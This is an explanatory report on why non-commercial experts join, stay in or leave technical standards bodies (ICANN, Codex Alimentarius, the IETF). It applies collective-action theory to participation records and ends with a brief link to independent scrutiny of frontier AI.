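# Keeping public-interest experts in technical governance: ICANN, Codex, the IETF and frontier AI

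## What are ICANN, Codex and the IETF, and who takes part in them?

ICANN, the Codex Alimentarius Commission and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) are international bodies that write technical rules. They cannot pass laws, but their decisions affect nearly everyone who eats packaged food or goes online. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit founded in 1998 that makes policy for internet domain names. Codex writes food standards. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up in the early 1960s. The IETF, which first met in 1986, develops the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet.

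ICANN, Codex and the IETF all let people from outside the industries their rules affect take part. A single rule can take years to write, and companies with money at stake can pay staff to follow the work throughout. People who take part on behalf of consumers or internet users often have no employer paying them to do so. Where these people have stayed involved, the reasons depend a good deal on how each body works.

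### ICANN

A registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain, the last part of an internet name, such as .org. A registrar sells names in it to the public. Country endings such as .fr mostly follow national rules, while ICANN's policies concern the generic endings. Names with generic endings made up about 65% of the world's domain names, according to Afnic's *ICANN* (2022), an introduction by the French registry. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government. Its power comes from contracts, because a firm that wants to run a generic ending, or to sell names in one as an accredited registrar, must sign an agreement with ICANN and follow the policies it adopts. Those policies determine, for example, which new endings may exist, which details about a domain's owner the public can see, and what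 a registrar must do about a customer who runs fraudulent sites.

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic names. Its four stakeholder groups represent registries, registrars, commercial users (businesses, trademark interests and internet service providers) and non-commercial users. The non-commercial group has two constituencies, one for civil-society organisations and individuals and one for non-profits concerned with running their own domains.

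A council of 21 manages the GNSO's work. Registries and registrars choose three councillors each, the commercial and non-commercial groups choose six each, and a nominating committee appoints the last three, one of them without a vote. The council votes in two houses. The house for registries and registrars has seven votes, the house for commercial and non-commercial groups has thirteen, and an ordinary motion needs a majority in both. The six non-commercial councillors therefore cannot block a policy that every other councillor supports.

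Ordinary internet users take part through a separate body called At-Large. ICANN's *At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC)* reports that it has 274 local groups and 270 individuals as members, organised in five regions. The regions choose ten of the advisory committee's fifteen members, and the nominating committee chooses the other five. The advisory committee may advise on anything ICANN does that affects individual users, and the board must explain how it responded, but the committee has no vote on the GNSO council. Its members are unpaid, though ICANN may reimburse their expenses.

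A proposal becomes policy by a long route, which the GNSO's *Policy Development Process Manual* (2026) lays out:

1. The board, the GNSO council or an advisory committee asks for a report on the issue. ICANN staff have 45 days to draft it, with extensions, and then take public comments for at least 30 days.
2. The council decides whether to start, and approves a charter that fixes the questions. If the request came from the board, no vote on starting is necessary.
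3. A working group collects evidence and statements from the stakeholder groups, then publishes an initial report for at least another 30 days of comment.
4. The working group sends a final report to the council. If the council approves the recommendations, they go to ICANN's board.

The board rarely rejects a recommendation, and it needs a two-thirds vote to reject one that a council supermajority backed (GNSO, 2014, flow chart). The policy for the round of new domain endings that ICANN scheduled for April 2026 took far longer than those minimum periods. In ICANN's *How it Works* (2026), the transcript of a session for newcomers in Mumbai, staff said the work began in about 2015, the initial report came in about 2018 and the final report in 2021. Implementation took up the years after that.

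Working groups do most of this work on video calls. One that began in March 2026 deals with DNS abuse, the use of domain names for things like phishing and malware. Its members are working out when a registrar that finds one abusive domain must check the same customer's other domains. They have to weigh the interests of fraud victims against the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong and the cost to registrars. ICANN's *2026-04-13 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026), the record of a 90-minute call, shows that the group had met seven times and had six more meetings planned before ICANN's June conference. Its final report is due in September 2027, according to ICANN's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*.

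Older guidance, including the *FAQ for Newcomers* from the non-commercial users' constituency (NCUC), says that in general anyone can join a working group. The GNSO council now favours a "representative" model, in which each part of ICANN appoints a fixed number of people. Mary Wong of ICANN's policy staff told the Mumbai audience that very large groups can struggle to make progress, and that technical subjects call for some expertise. According to ICANN's *Members and Mailing List*, registrars may appoint up to four members to the DNS abuse group and twelve other bodies up to two each, for a maximum of 28. *Action Items and high-level notes* (Hamza, 2025), written by a member of ICANN's staff, records that At-Large and some non-commercial participants wanted a mixed model that also included open places, while the majority cited efficiency, continuity and expertise.

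### Codex Alimentarius

Codex's members are governments, and its standards cover pesticide residues, additives, contaminants, hygiene, labelling and the composition of particular foods. According to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*, a government or an existing committee usually proposes a new text, with a paper setting out its aims and timetable. The full Commission decides whether to go ahead. Members and observers then comment on a draft in two rounds before the Commission adopts it. The process has eight formal steps and can take several years. Specialist committees, hosted by different countries, debate the details. Turkey's Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry lists the United States as host for food hygiene, China for additives and Canada for labelling.

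Codex texts are voluntary, and no one can enforce them until a country writes them into its own law. Trade law still gives countries a reason to follow them. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has treated Codex standards as the international benchmark for food safety. If a country's rules conform to Codex, they are presumed lawful. A country may set stricter rules, but it must be able to justify them scientifically if a trading partner brings a dispute. A companion agreement on technical barriers to trade covers matters such as labelling. Peru used it in 2002 to win a case against a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, and its main evidence was a Codex standard for canned sardines. After 1995, the wording of a Codex text could open or close an export market, so exporters had good reason to care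 who drafted it.

Each government picks its own delegation, which may include officials, academics, consumer advocates and industry advisers. A food company's scientist can therefore attend either on a national delegation or with a trade association that has observer status. Observers are accredited organisations that may speak and submit papers but not vote. Codex Alimentarius' *Observers* lists 246 of them: 59 intergovernmental organisations, 16 United Nations bodies and 171 non-governmental organisations. The non-governmental organisations include CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, and the trade association for special dietary foods. More than 20 of the observers are international consumer associations, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Consumers*, and the chair calls on them after the member governments have spoken.

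### The IETF

The IETF publishes its standards as Requests for Comments (RFCs). These are also voluntary, but they matter because the makers of browsers, phones and network equipment follow them. Some choices in them that look purely technical have wider effects. For example, the design of the system for looking up domain names affects whether a network operator can see which sites a person visits.

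The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join by subscribing to a working group's mailing list, which is free, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of an employer or a state. *Practical guidance to the IETF / IRTF* (Iwanska, 2025), a guide for civil-society organisations, counts 129 active working groups, plus 16 groups in the IRTF, a sister body for longer-term research. The IETF holds three week-long meetings a year. Work on a standard begins when somebody writes a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, and persuades a working group to adopt it. The group revises the text on its mailing list, often over many versions. When the chairs judge that the group agrees, the draft goes to a wider review and then to a steering group of senior participants, which approves it for publication.

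The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of the term. The chair judges whether the group has properly considered each technical objection and either fixed the problem or given a reason for living with it, rather than counting votes. A draft with a hundred supporters and five opponents still lacks consensus if nobody has answered the opponents' objections. But if an objector whose point the group has already answered recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it, the chair may still go ahead. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, because a hum gives a sense of the room without looking like a ballot. Final decisions should be made on the mailing list, and anyone who thinks a chair has judged wrongly can appeal.

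In theory this suits a lone outsider well, since one good objection can hold up a draft that large companies want. But the objection has to be technical, and the chair decides whether the group has answered it. Iwanska calls the chairs' position very influential for this reason. Resnick also conceded that the IETF often fell short of its own principle. By 2014 many of its decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes, and some people gave up arguing, which chairs could mistake for agreement.

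### Who counts as a public-interest expert

A public-interest expert is a person with relevant technical or policy skill who takes part on behalf of users, consumers, workers or the public, rather than a firm or trade body with a financial stake. The *Charter* of ICANN's non-commercial group, the NCSG, comes close to this definition. It covers organisations working on areas such as consumer protection, human rights, education and research, but also families who register a domain for personal use, who need no expertise.

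Many people are borderline cases under this definition. For example, an academic who studies network security may have a laboratory grant from a browser maker. The academic still fits the definition if the grant pays for unrelated research and they can argue against the company without losing it, but not if the company pays for their trips to the IETF. Consumer groups with industry money need similar care, because a group's name doesn't show whether it is independent. A group that would have to close if food companies withdrew their support is a poor judge of those companies, even if its staff are sincere.

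Government scientists are harder to classify, so it makes sense to count them separately. Many have no commercial interest and know more about toxicology than anyone else at the meeting. But on a Codex delegation they represent a state, which may want to protect its exporters. The Turkish ministry's account of the procedure mentions comments on members' economic interests as a normal part of it. Government scientists also draw a public salary, so paying for their time is hardly a problem.

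Volunteers at the IETF usually work for firms. An engineer may care a great deal about privacy and argue for it even when that is inconvenient for the employer. Resnick's document defending minority objections has Qualcomm, the chip maker, printed beside the author's name. But if the employer provides the time and the air fare, it can also withdraw them, so the engineer falls outside the definition. The definition does include someone who does the work in the evenings, at their own expense and on matters outside the employer's business. Attendance lists record affiliations but not motives, so any count based on them will misclassify some people.

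### Access, attendance, contribution and staying

People who call a standards body "open" usually mean that outsiders have a right to attend its meetings or join its mailing list. Whether they take part depends partly on money. Registration for an IETF meeting in 2025 cost between $160 and $1,200, before flights and a week of hotels, although the IETF waives the fee for any number of remote participants. People may also stay away when taking part costs them little or nothing. When ICANN's At-Large committee argued for open working groups, it also proposed regular reminders to volunteers who had joined but did not seem to attend calls or write to the mailing list.

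Not everyone who attends a meeting can help change a draft. The DNS abuse group at ICANN has particularly explicit rules about who can. Members deliberate and take part in the final consensus call. "Participants" join the discussion and drafting but not the consensus call. Observers may listen to every meeting but may not post in the chat or email the group, and must pass any comments through a representative. The formal barrier is much lower at the IETF, where anyone may post an objection or submit a draft, but writing one that engineers take seriously requires technical knowledge and a lot of persistence.

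Staying involved for years is another form of participation, and it may matter most. Iwanska warns civil-society groups that successful advocacy at the IETF often takes years, with months between versions of a draft, and that the community values seniority. Afnic says that some companies can finance "permanent" representatives in ICANN working groups, that volunteers cannot keep up, and that under a consensus rule the people who know what they want and attend everything generally win. The usual measure of staying is retention, the share of participants active in one year who are still active in the next. This measure can mislead because some departures are compulsory. A GNSO councillor, for example, must normally step down after two consecutive two-year terms, but may well continue in a working group.

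### The connection with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. People who worry about these models want independent scrutiny, meaning examination by people whose pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the developer's approval. A consumer advocate at Codex would recognize the obstacles. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, the work goes on for years, and the public that would benefit does not pay anyone to do it. ICANN, Codex and the IETF have faced this problem for decades. Between them, they and their donors have tried travel grants, pooled funds, reserved seats and salaried specialists, and the results are on record. The comparison is loose because these bodies write rules in fairly open meetings, whereas an outside examiner of an AI model may need access that only its developer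 can give.

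## Why would experts without a commercial stake drop out?

The usual explanation, from economics, is a collective-action problem, in which many people would gain from an effort but each does better by leaving it to others. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest often won't organise to defend it, even if all of them are rational and agree about what they want. Social scientists had previously assumed that they would.

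### Olson's argument

A public good is something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. National defence is the standard example, but Olson pointed out that achieving any shared goal provides a public good to the people who share it. If ICANN adopts a rule that hides domain owners' home addresses, the rule protects owners who have never heard of ICANN as well as those who spent three years arguing for it.

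He then compared one member's gain with the cost. Let V be the total gain to the group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of getting it. The member gains F × V, so paying the full cost alone makes sense only if F × V is greater than C. In a group of four, F may be a quarter and one member may well be better off paying for everything, but in a group of millions F is so small that no member would be better off doing so.

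Small groups also spend too little on their shared goals. A paying member weighs each extra dollar against their own share of the benefit and ignores what everyone else gains, so they stop when more spending would still be worth it for the group. The member with the most at stake usually bears a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson argued that fear of the whole effort collapsing would not lead a sensible person to contribute to a large organisation. He compared the situation to a competitive market, where every firm would like a higher price and together they could get one by producing less. But a single small firm that cuts its output just loses sales, because the price hardly moves. In the same way, losing one member's dues barely affects a large organisation, so nobody else changes their plans.

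A large group will therefore act only if somebody compels its members to contribute, as governments do with taxes, or offers them a selective incentive. This is a benefit that only contributors receive, such as a salary, a useful contact or a reputation.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a working group is drafting a rule on domain names. The rule would cost 50 million internet users $2 each, or $100 million in total, and would bring four firms $5 million each, or $20 million in total. Following the work properly for a year costs $150,000 per expert, made up of $15,000 for travel and fees and $135,000 for the expert's time. These figures are invented.

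No expert can be sure of changing the outcome, so it helps to ask how much difference one would have to make to be worth the money.

| Who is paying | Amount at stake | Change in the odds that would justify $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | $5 million | 3 percentage points |
| All four firms together | $20 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| One user | $2 | None, since even certain success would not be worth it |
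| All users together | $100 million | 0.15 percentage points |

A firm will hire an expert if it thinks that doing so raises its chance of getting the rule it wants by more than three percentage points. It will probably hire a second for the same reason. Users as a group have a far stronger case, because they would come out ahead even if their expert raised their chance by only a fifth of a point. Each user's share would be only 0.3 cents, but collecting it from 50 million people would cost much more than 0.3 cents a head, and a user who refused to pay would get the same protection as everyone else.

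The expert could also work for nothing. She would bear $150,000 in lost income and expenses, and as an internet user she would save $2 if she succeeded. Several people therefore work full-time to secure the firms' $20 million gain, while nobody works full-time to prevent the users' $100 million loss unless someone other than the users pays. *Special Interest Politics*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, describes a similar imbalance with an air-pollution rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and benefit the average American by $10. The companies are likely to lobby much harder than the people who would benefit.

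The example also shows where the market comparison is weak. A working group is much smaller than a market, and people notice when a member leaves. ICANN's group on DNS abuse has at most 28 members, and at the IETF one sound objection can hold up a draft. An expert on the users' side may well know that her presence matters a great deal, but the people she helps have no practical way to pay her.

### Why someone who has started might stop

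Olson wrote mostly about whether people contribute, and less about whether they continue. But the $150,000 is a yearly cost, and the policy for ICANN's latest round of new domain endings took about six years to reach a final report. A volunteer may have enough savings, or a patient enough employer, to take part for one year but not for six.

Some of the rewards also come early. A newcomer to a standards body learns a lot and meets many people in the first year, but gains less from the fourth. Meanwhile, her skills become more valuable to the firms involved, which can offer her a salary for roughly the same work. If she accepts, she still takes part, but she no longer counts as a public-interest expert.

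Experience, however, gives experts a reason to stay. Olson noted that the first unit of a public good usually takes the most resources to provide, because a group has to set itself up before it can achieve anything. Learning how ICANN or the IETF works is setup work of this kind. An expert who has already learned this will get more done in her third year than in her first. It's hard to tell from theory alone whether this effect is larger than the pressure to leave, and the answer probably varies with people's savings and outside income.

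### When large groups win anyway

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in the 1970s that the politics of a rule depends on whom it burdens and whom it benefits. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) sets out the scheme, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) gives the names that Wilson later used.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
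| A few bear the costs | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| Many bear the costs | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

The invented domain-name rule is a case of client politics. Gustavsson reports that Wilson expected the industry in such cases to keep the subject quiet, so that the people paying would have no reason to organise. In entrepreneurial politics, by contrast, politicians can gain a lot by attacking a visible evil on behalf of a large public, and they often win. For example, the United States passed car-safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised businesses. Wilson therefore rejected the simple version of capture theory, in which regulated industries always get the rules they want.

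This is a real limit on Olson's argument, but I doubt it would be much comfort to a consumer advocate at Codex.

 

Public anger can push a new law through a legislature in a few months, but people at a standards body mostly settle or revise details over years, with little press coverage. Wilson thought that a major new policy needs a shift in public opinion, while later amendments depend more on who gains and who loses.

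DeLong also relays a question from the legal scholar Peter Schuck about what happens when nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is common in technical work. Few internet users could say whether a change to the way computers look up domain names would help or harm them. Someone with the right training has to work that out before the public can get angry about it, and that person also needs to be paid.

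### Organisers and patrons

In 1969 Robert Salisbury, another political scientist, shifted attention from a group's members to its founders. He compared an organiser to a small-business owner who invests money and effort at the start, offers members something they value, and makes a living from what they pay. The political scientist Paul Sabatier points out that Salisbury kept Olson's assumption of material self-interest, and that most later scholars gave political beliefs a larger role. Either way, a group needs someone who can afford to run it.

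In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Jack Walker (1983) studied where interest groups got their money. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 American associations concerned with national policy, and 564 returned usable answers. He compared groups whose members worked mainly in profit-making businesses with "citizen groups", which anyone could join whatever their job. Outside money had helped start 89% of the citizen groups, compared with 34% of the business groups.

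The difference persisted after the groups were running. In 1980, citizen groups got on average 36% of their revenue from dues and 43% from outside gifts and grants, compared with 77% and 3% for business groups. Walker used the term "patrons" for the outside funders: foundations, government agencies, rich individuals and other organisations that pay for a group's work in place of its beneficiaries. Groups that started with money from one kind of patron also tended to keep getting money from that kind.

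Selective incentives explained much less than Olson's theory would suggest. Only about 15% of the citizen groups offered insurance, and insurance commissions and services to individuals brought in about 1% of their revenue on average. One pair of linked associations for retired people did grow from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979 by offering insurance, tours and discounts.

Walker's example of what happens when a patron leaves is Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing movement with more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966. Its main income was a series of grants from the car workers' union. When the union ended them, the movement's staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once. However, the movement was already splitting into factions, and the union left because the movement had become too radical, so it might have fallen apart even with the grants.

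His survey has a similar weakness. It reached only groups that still existed in 1980, so it cannot show how many others had lasted for a while without a patron and then disbanded, or how many had lost a patron and continued on a smaller scale. He did not observe what would happen if all patrons vanished, but he guessed, reasonably given his figures, that the groups left would be a few unstable protest movements and some close-knit trades and communities.

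*Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) argued that researchers had focused on the members and patrons who supply a group's resources, and knew little about what its leaders do or why. Leaders and patrons both matter, since a founder can start a group that needs a foundation's money to last. According to *Resources and Agendas* (2021), a reassessment of Walker's work, groups start either through an existing membership or through access to patrons and other resources. Internet users and food shoppers have no shared workplace or profession through which to find each other, so their advocates are likely to need patrons.

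Patrons have preferences. Among the groups that answered Walker's questions about the role of government, 46% of those with government money wanted more intervention in society, compared with 21% of those without it. He took this as a sign that agencies fund groups that already agree with them. A patron can also ruin a group's reputation. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 after its years of funding from the Central Intelligence Agency became public.

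### A few committed people

In the 1980s the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell questioned the claim that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. They pointed out that many public goods take no more work or money to provide when more people benefit. Correcting a flaw in an internet protocol, for example, takes the same work whether it protects five million people or five billion. A larger population is also more likely to include a few people with an unusually strong interest and the means to act on it, whom Oliver and Marwell called a critical mass.

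In the invented example, if one user in ten million has the skill and determination to fight the rule, there are five such users. Five good people can make a big difference in a working group of 28. Olson allowed for something like this, since he thought groups with very unequal members were more likely to get what they needed. But the five still have to find each other, and each has to cover $150,000 a year. With so few of them, losing two would also matter a lot.

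The political economist Elinor Ostrom challenged the "zero contribution thesis", the prediction that self-interested people will give nothing. In laboratory games where players can pay into a common pot, most people give a substantial amount at first. Contributions usually fall over the rounds, but they hold up better if players can talk to each other or penalise those who give nothing. Ostrom also studied fisheries and irrigation systems that local people had kept going for generations. The successful ones tended to have clear membership, rules that users had helped to write, and mild penalties for a first offence.

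The few dozen public-interest experts at a standards body might be able to organize their work as an irrigation village does, because they know each other and can see who does the work. It's hard to see how 50 million strangers could do the same. The experts could share out the drafts, take turns at meetings and follow up with people who go quiet, much as ICANN's At-Large committee proposed to do with absent volunteers. These arrangements would spread the work more fairly and might prevent some burnout, but they wouldn't provide the experts with an income.

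### The volunteers who turn up

The obvious objection is that some people do volunteer. The members of ICANN's At-Large committee are unpaid, and more than 20 international consumer associations have observer status at Codex. Walker compared America's interest groups to flying bumblebees because they keep going even though political scientists can't explain how.

One reply is that some people take part because they believe in the cause. Olson doubted that belief could sustain a large organisation, noting that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. But a state needs money from nearly everyone, while a working group may need only three or four determined people. Olson also wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations, and a privacy advocate at the IETF has a good deal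 in common with a charity worker. Belief in the cause therefore explains well why some people come, but it is less useful for explaining how they can afford to stay.

Another reply is that taking part helps people's careers. A graduate student who helps write an internet standard has something to show employers, and a consultant may meet clients. These benefits are selective incentives, so they fit Olson's theory. But many people who take part for these reasons will probably leave once they have the job or reputation they wanted.

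Employer support also explains some participation. Walker observed that many members of occupational groups charged their dues and travel to their firms or agencies, and thought that many would not have taken part otherwise. A university can cover the same expenses for a professor. An expert who appears to be a volunteer may also be paid a salary for the time, and may drop out when a new head of department has other priorities.

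If the satisfaction of doing good counts as a selective incentive, anyone who turns up must have had an incentive, and no attendance record could contradict the theory. The theory is more useful when limited to things outsiders can check, such as salaries, grants and job changes.

### Four predictions

With that restriction, the theory makes four predictions that records can test.

1. Commercial participants will outnumber public-interest experts. This is a fairly weak test, because companies also employ most of the people with the relevant skills. It would be more telling if the gap were wider in long, technical projects than in short ones, and wider among people in their fifth year than among newcomers.

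2. Paying for travel will raise attendance more than it raises sustained drafting. In the invented example, a travel grant covers $15,000 of the $150,000 and leaves the expert to find the other 90%. It also rewards her for going to the meeting, whatever she does in the months between meetings. If funded travellers turned out to write and revise texts for years at the same rate as salaried participants, the prediction would be wrong.

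3. Paid time will matter more than open doors. Free mailing lists and fee waivers should bring in many names and rather few regular contributors, while a salary should keep a small number of people at work. The difficulty in testing this is that funders tend to choose people who have already shown commitment. A fair comparison would follow similar people with and without pay, or the same people before and after they got it.

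4. Groups that depend on patrons will shrink when the patrons leave. As the student movement's collapse suggests, a patron may leave because a group is already failing, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The best evidence would come from patrons who left for reasons of their own, such as a fund that reached its planned end date or a foundation that changed its priorities.

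## How many non-commercial participants do the records show?

The theory's first prediction was that commercial participants would outnumber public-interest experts. They do at ICANN and Codex, usually by a wide margin, although the size of the gap depends a lot on whom researchers count and where. Several of the published percentages don't match the counts they are based on.

### ICANN's working groups, 2008–2009

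By 2009 some chairs in the GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic names, were cancelling calls because too few people had joined. For the *GNSO Participation Study* (2009), ICANN's policy staff went through the attendance logs of eleven groups from early 2008 to about September 2009 to find out how bad the problem was. Five were policy working groups on matters such as expired domains and transfers between registrars. The other six were teams reforming the GNSO's own procedures.

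Registrars, registries and business users each had at least one person in all eleven groups, while noncommercial users had someone in seven and internet service providers in six. On average, registrars supplied more than four people per group and noncommercial users slightly less than one. The staff also calculated how often at least one person from each constituency was present.

| Constituency | Present at policy sessions (91) | Present at reform sessions (75) |
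|---|---|---|
| Registrars | 98% | 71% |
| Registries | 85% | 89% |
| Business users | 81% | 57% |
| Intellectual property interests | 56% | 48% |
| Internet service providers | 0% | 51% |
| Noncommercial users | 15% | 29% |
| Others | 82% | 57% |

This table counts every session, so some of its figures are lower than the staff's averages. The staff reported 33% for noncommercial users in the policy groups because they left out the three groups where those users had no one. Averaging all five groups equally gives 12%, and pooling their sessions gives 15% (14 of 91). The session counts were calculated from the staff's rounded percentages, and they add up to the 166 sessions the study covered.

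Lack of money can't fully explain the gap. Internet service providers are businesses, yet they attended none of the policy sessions and about half of the reform sessions. They may have had little at stake in rules about expired domains, which directly affect a registrar's income. Noncommercial users may also have chosen sessions by what was at stake for them. They attended none of one group's 28 sessions on transfers between registrars, but 11 of the 30 sessions on "fast flux", a technique criminals use to hide a website by rapidly changing the addresses behind its name.

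Travel costs can't explain much of it either, because most of this work took place on conference calls. A volunteer needed only a telephone and enough free time every week. This fits the prediction that being paid for the time matters more than being allowed to take part, but it also fits the simpler explanation that noncommercial users found most of the subjects dull.

The 15% probably understates how often someone attended to speak for the public, because the staff counted At-Large representatives under "others", together with government advisers, nominating committee appointees and unaffiliated individuals. At least one of these people attended 82% of the policy sessions, but the published figures don't show how many of them came from At-Large.

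A more serious problem for studying who stays is that the staff removed people who had formally resigned from a group, along with those who had signed up but never attended. This was a reasonable way to measure attendance among active members, but it excluded many of the dropouts from the data.

### ICANN since 2009

Later evidence is less complete. Westlake Governance's *GNSO Review* (2015), an independent evaluation, found little central data on participation rates by constituency, the number of new volunteers or retention. The reviewers relied instead on documents, about 40 interviews and a survey that 152 people completed. The noncommercial users' constituency was the only one with no executive committee member among the survey's respondents, so the evidence is weakest for the group this section is about.

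Westlake Governance's draft *Review of Generic Names Supporting Organization* (2015) reported that comparatively few volunteers did most of the work in working groups. About 80% of participants were men, and most came from North America and Europe. It found no evidence that working groups were closed to anyone, and recommended that the GNSO regularly publish statistics on who takes part.

ICANN publishes attendance figures for its public meetings by region but not by interest. ICANN's *By the Numbers Report* (2026) lists 1,939 attendees, including staff and board members, for the June 2026 meeting in Seville. Of these, 725 came from Europe, nearly twice as many as at the previous meeting, in Mumbai. Attendance from Asia, Australia and the Pacific fell from 1,098 in Mumbai to 390 in Seville. Similarly, ICANN's *By the Numbers* (2023) shows that North Americans made up 768 of 1,767 attendees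 at a meeting in Washington. Many people evidently attend when the meeting is close to home, and both totals include those who joined online. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people follow the work all year.

In 2016 Afnic studied 190 people in leading positions at ICANN. According to CircleID's *How Diverse Is ICANN?*, about 74% were men and 63% had English as their first language. We can't tell from these figures how many were non-commercial participants, because a male English-speaker could be a registrar's lawyer or a privacy campaigner.

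The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) has kept its own list of its members in each working group. It lists six people for a group on protecting the names of international organisations, for example, and some people appear under several groups. This is consistent with the reviewers' remark that a few volunteers do most of the work, but the list doesn't record whether anyone attended.

*Unbalanced ICANN Working Group Participation Harms Domain Name Owners*, a 2021 blog post, used a better method. It tallied call attendance and mailing-list messages in one working group, which was dealing with domain disputes that involve bodies such as the United Nations, and blamed lopsided participation for the group's proposals. The blogger strongly opposed those proposals, so somebody neutral should check the tally before anyone relies on it. The records are public, and a researcher could make the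 same tally for every recent working group.

### Who attends Codex meetings

Codex publishes a list of participants after each committee meeting, usually with the organisation each person works for. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) uses these lists to count participants in the nutrition committee from 2015 to 2019, when the committee was revising its standard for follow-up formula (milk products for children aged six months to three years). *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the food labelling committee's five meetings between 2016 and 2023.

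| Committee | Type of participant | Industry | Civil society | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition, 2015–2019 | National delegates | 28.5% | 1.1% | Boatwright and colleagues |
| Nutrition, 2015–2019 | Observers | 70.8% | 13.8% | Boatwright and colleagues |
| Labelling, 2016–2023 | National delegates | 16.1% | 0.9% | Boatwright and colleagues |
| Labelling, 2016–2023 | Observers | 84.2% or 63.1% | 12.2% or 9.1% | Boatwright and colleagues |

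An average Codex nutrition meeting had 63 industry employees in national delegations and two or three people from civil society. At labelling meetings the averages were 34 and two. Only the delegations can vote, and they do so only when the committee can't reach consensus. Officials from ministries other than health, such as agriculture and trade, were the largest group at both committees, making up 37% of delegates on nutrition and 60% on labelling.

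The last row has two sets of figures because the paper's summary and results section give different numbers. In both, there are about seven industry observers for every civil-society observer, so that ratio is safer to use than either percentage. The gap is smaller for organisations than for people. Over the five meetings, 34 industry organisations and 12 civil-society organisations attended as observers, which suggests the industry groups sent more people each or came more often.

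A Brazilian team got similar numbers for the nutrition committee. Silva, de Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, counted 137 private-interest participants in 2017 and 164 in 2018, including both delegates and observers. Adding Boatwright's counts of industry observers in those years to her average for industry delegates gives about 140 and 162. Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, put industry at more than 40% of all participants in the 2019 nutrition meeting and exactly a third in that year's labelling meeting. Russ and Boatwright worked together on one of these papers and share other co-authors, so their figures are not fully independent, and the agreement with the Brazilian figures is reassuring.

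Silva and colleagues found that private interests averaged 42% of participants and public interests 58% over the eleven sessions from 2009 to 2019. They counted every government official as a public interest, including those from trade ministries. By the definition used here, most of that 58% would not be public-interest experts.

The averages for individual countries have the same fault as ICANN's, but here it makes industry look stronger, because they leave out years in which a country had no industry delegates. Sudan attended ten sessions, sending no industry delegates to nine and only industry delegates to one. Its printed average is 100%, but the correct figure is 10%.

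Another, much smaller error concerns Codex's accredited observers. In *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling*, Thow, Jones and colleagues (2020) reported that 13 of the 225 observers, or 10%, represented public interests. The correct share is 5.8%, or 8.5% if the 72 intergovernmental organisations are excluded. Codex says it has more than 20 international consumer associations, so even the count of 13 depends on who classifies the observers.

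Accreditation is also a poor guide to who attends meetings on a particular subject. When the labelling committee discussed front-of-pack labels in May 2019, Thow and colleagues counted 19 industry observers and seven from public-interest groups. Public-interest groups therefore supplied more than a quarter of these observers, a far higher share than the accreditation list would suggest. However, the Coca-Cola Company had nine people at the meeting, including five in the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile.

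### What the committees decided

Public-health advocates were outnumbered in the debates over follow-up formula, but they did not lose every argument. Boatwright and colleagues followed three disputes up to the end of 2019.

The fiercest dispute was about cross-promotion, here meaning packaging toddler formula so that it also advertises the same company's baby formula. Helen Keller International, a health charity, pointed out that many manufacturers number their products 1, 2 and 3 by age, presenting them as a single range. Kenya and Tanzania said that similar labels had led to children drinking the wrong product. The United States, the European Union and the industry's trade association replied that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion, or that a ban would be too prescriptive.

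Eleven delegations had wanted to prohibit cross-promotion by name, but they eventually agreed to delete the term "in the spirit of compromise". The committee decided that follow-up formula labels could not refer to infant formula, but according to Russ and colleagues, it did not explicitly stop companies from making the two products' packages look alike. Health advocates also obtained a footnote saying that some countries regulate these products as breast-milk substitutes, which might help a country defend strict rules in a trade dispute. The United States opposed the footnote, and it was still in draft when Russ and colleagues wrote.

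The companies disagreed about protein. Dairy producers wanted a high maximum, while other formula makers wanted a low minimum. Kenya and Tanzania feared that a low minimum would harm children whose families watered down the product and had little other protein to give them. Norway worried about the risks of too much protein. The committee raised the proposed minimum to 1.8 grams per 100 kilocalories and set a maximum of 3.0 grams for babies under one. The old standard had allowed up to 5.5 grams.

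The committee banned added sucrose and fructose in products for children over one, although the United States, Australia and New Zealand had argued against the ban. It still allowed some in products for younger babies "if needed". Health advocates got much of what they wanted on protein and sugar, but less on labelling.

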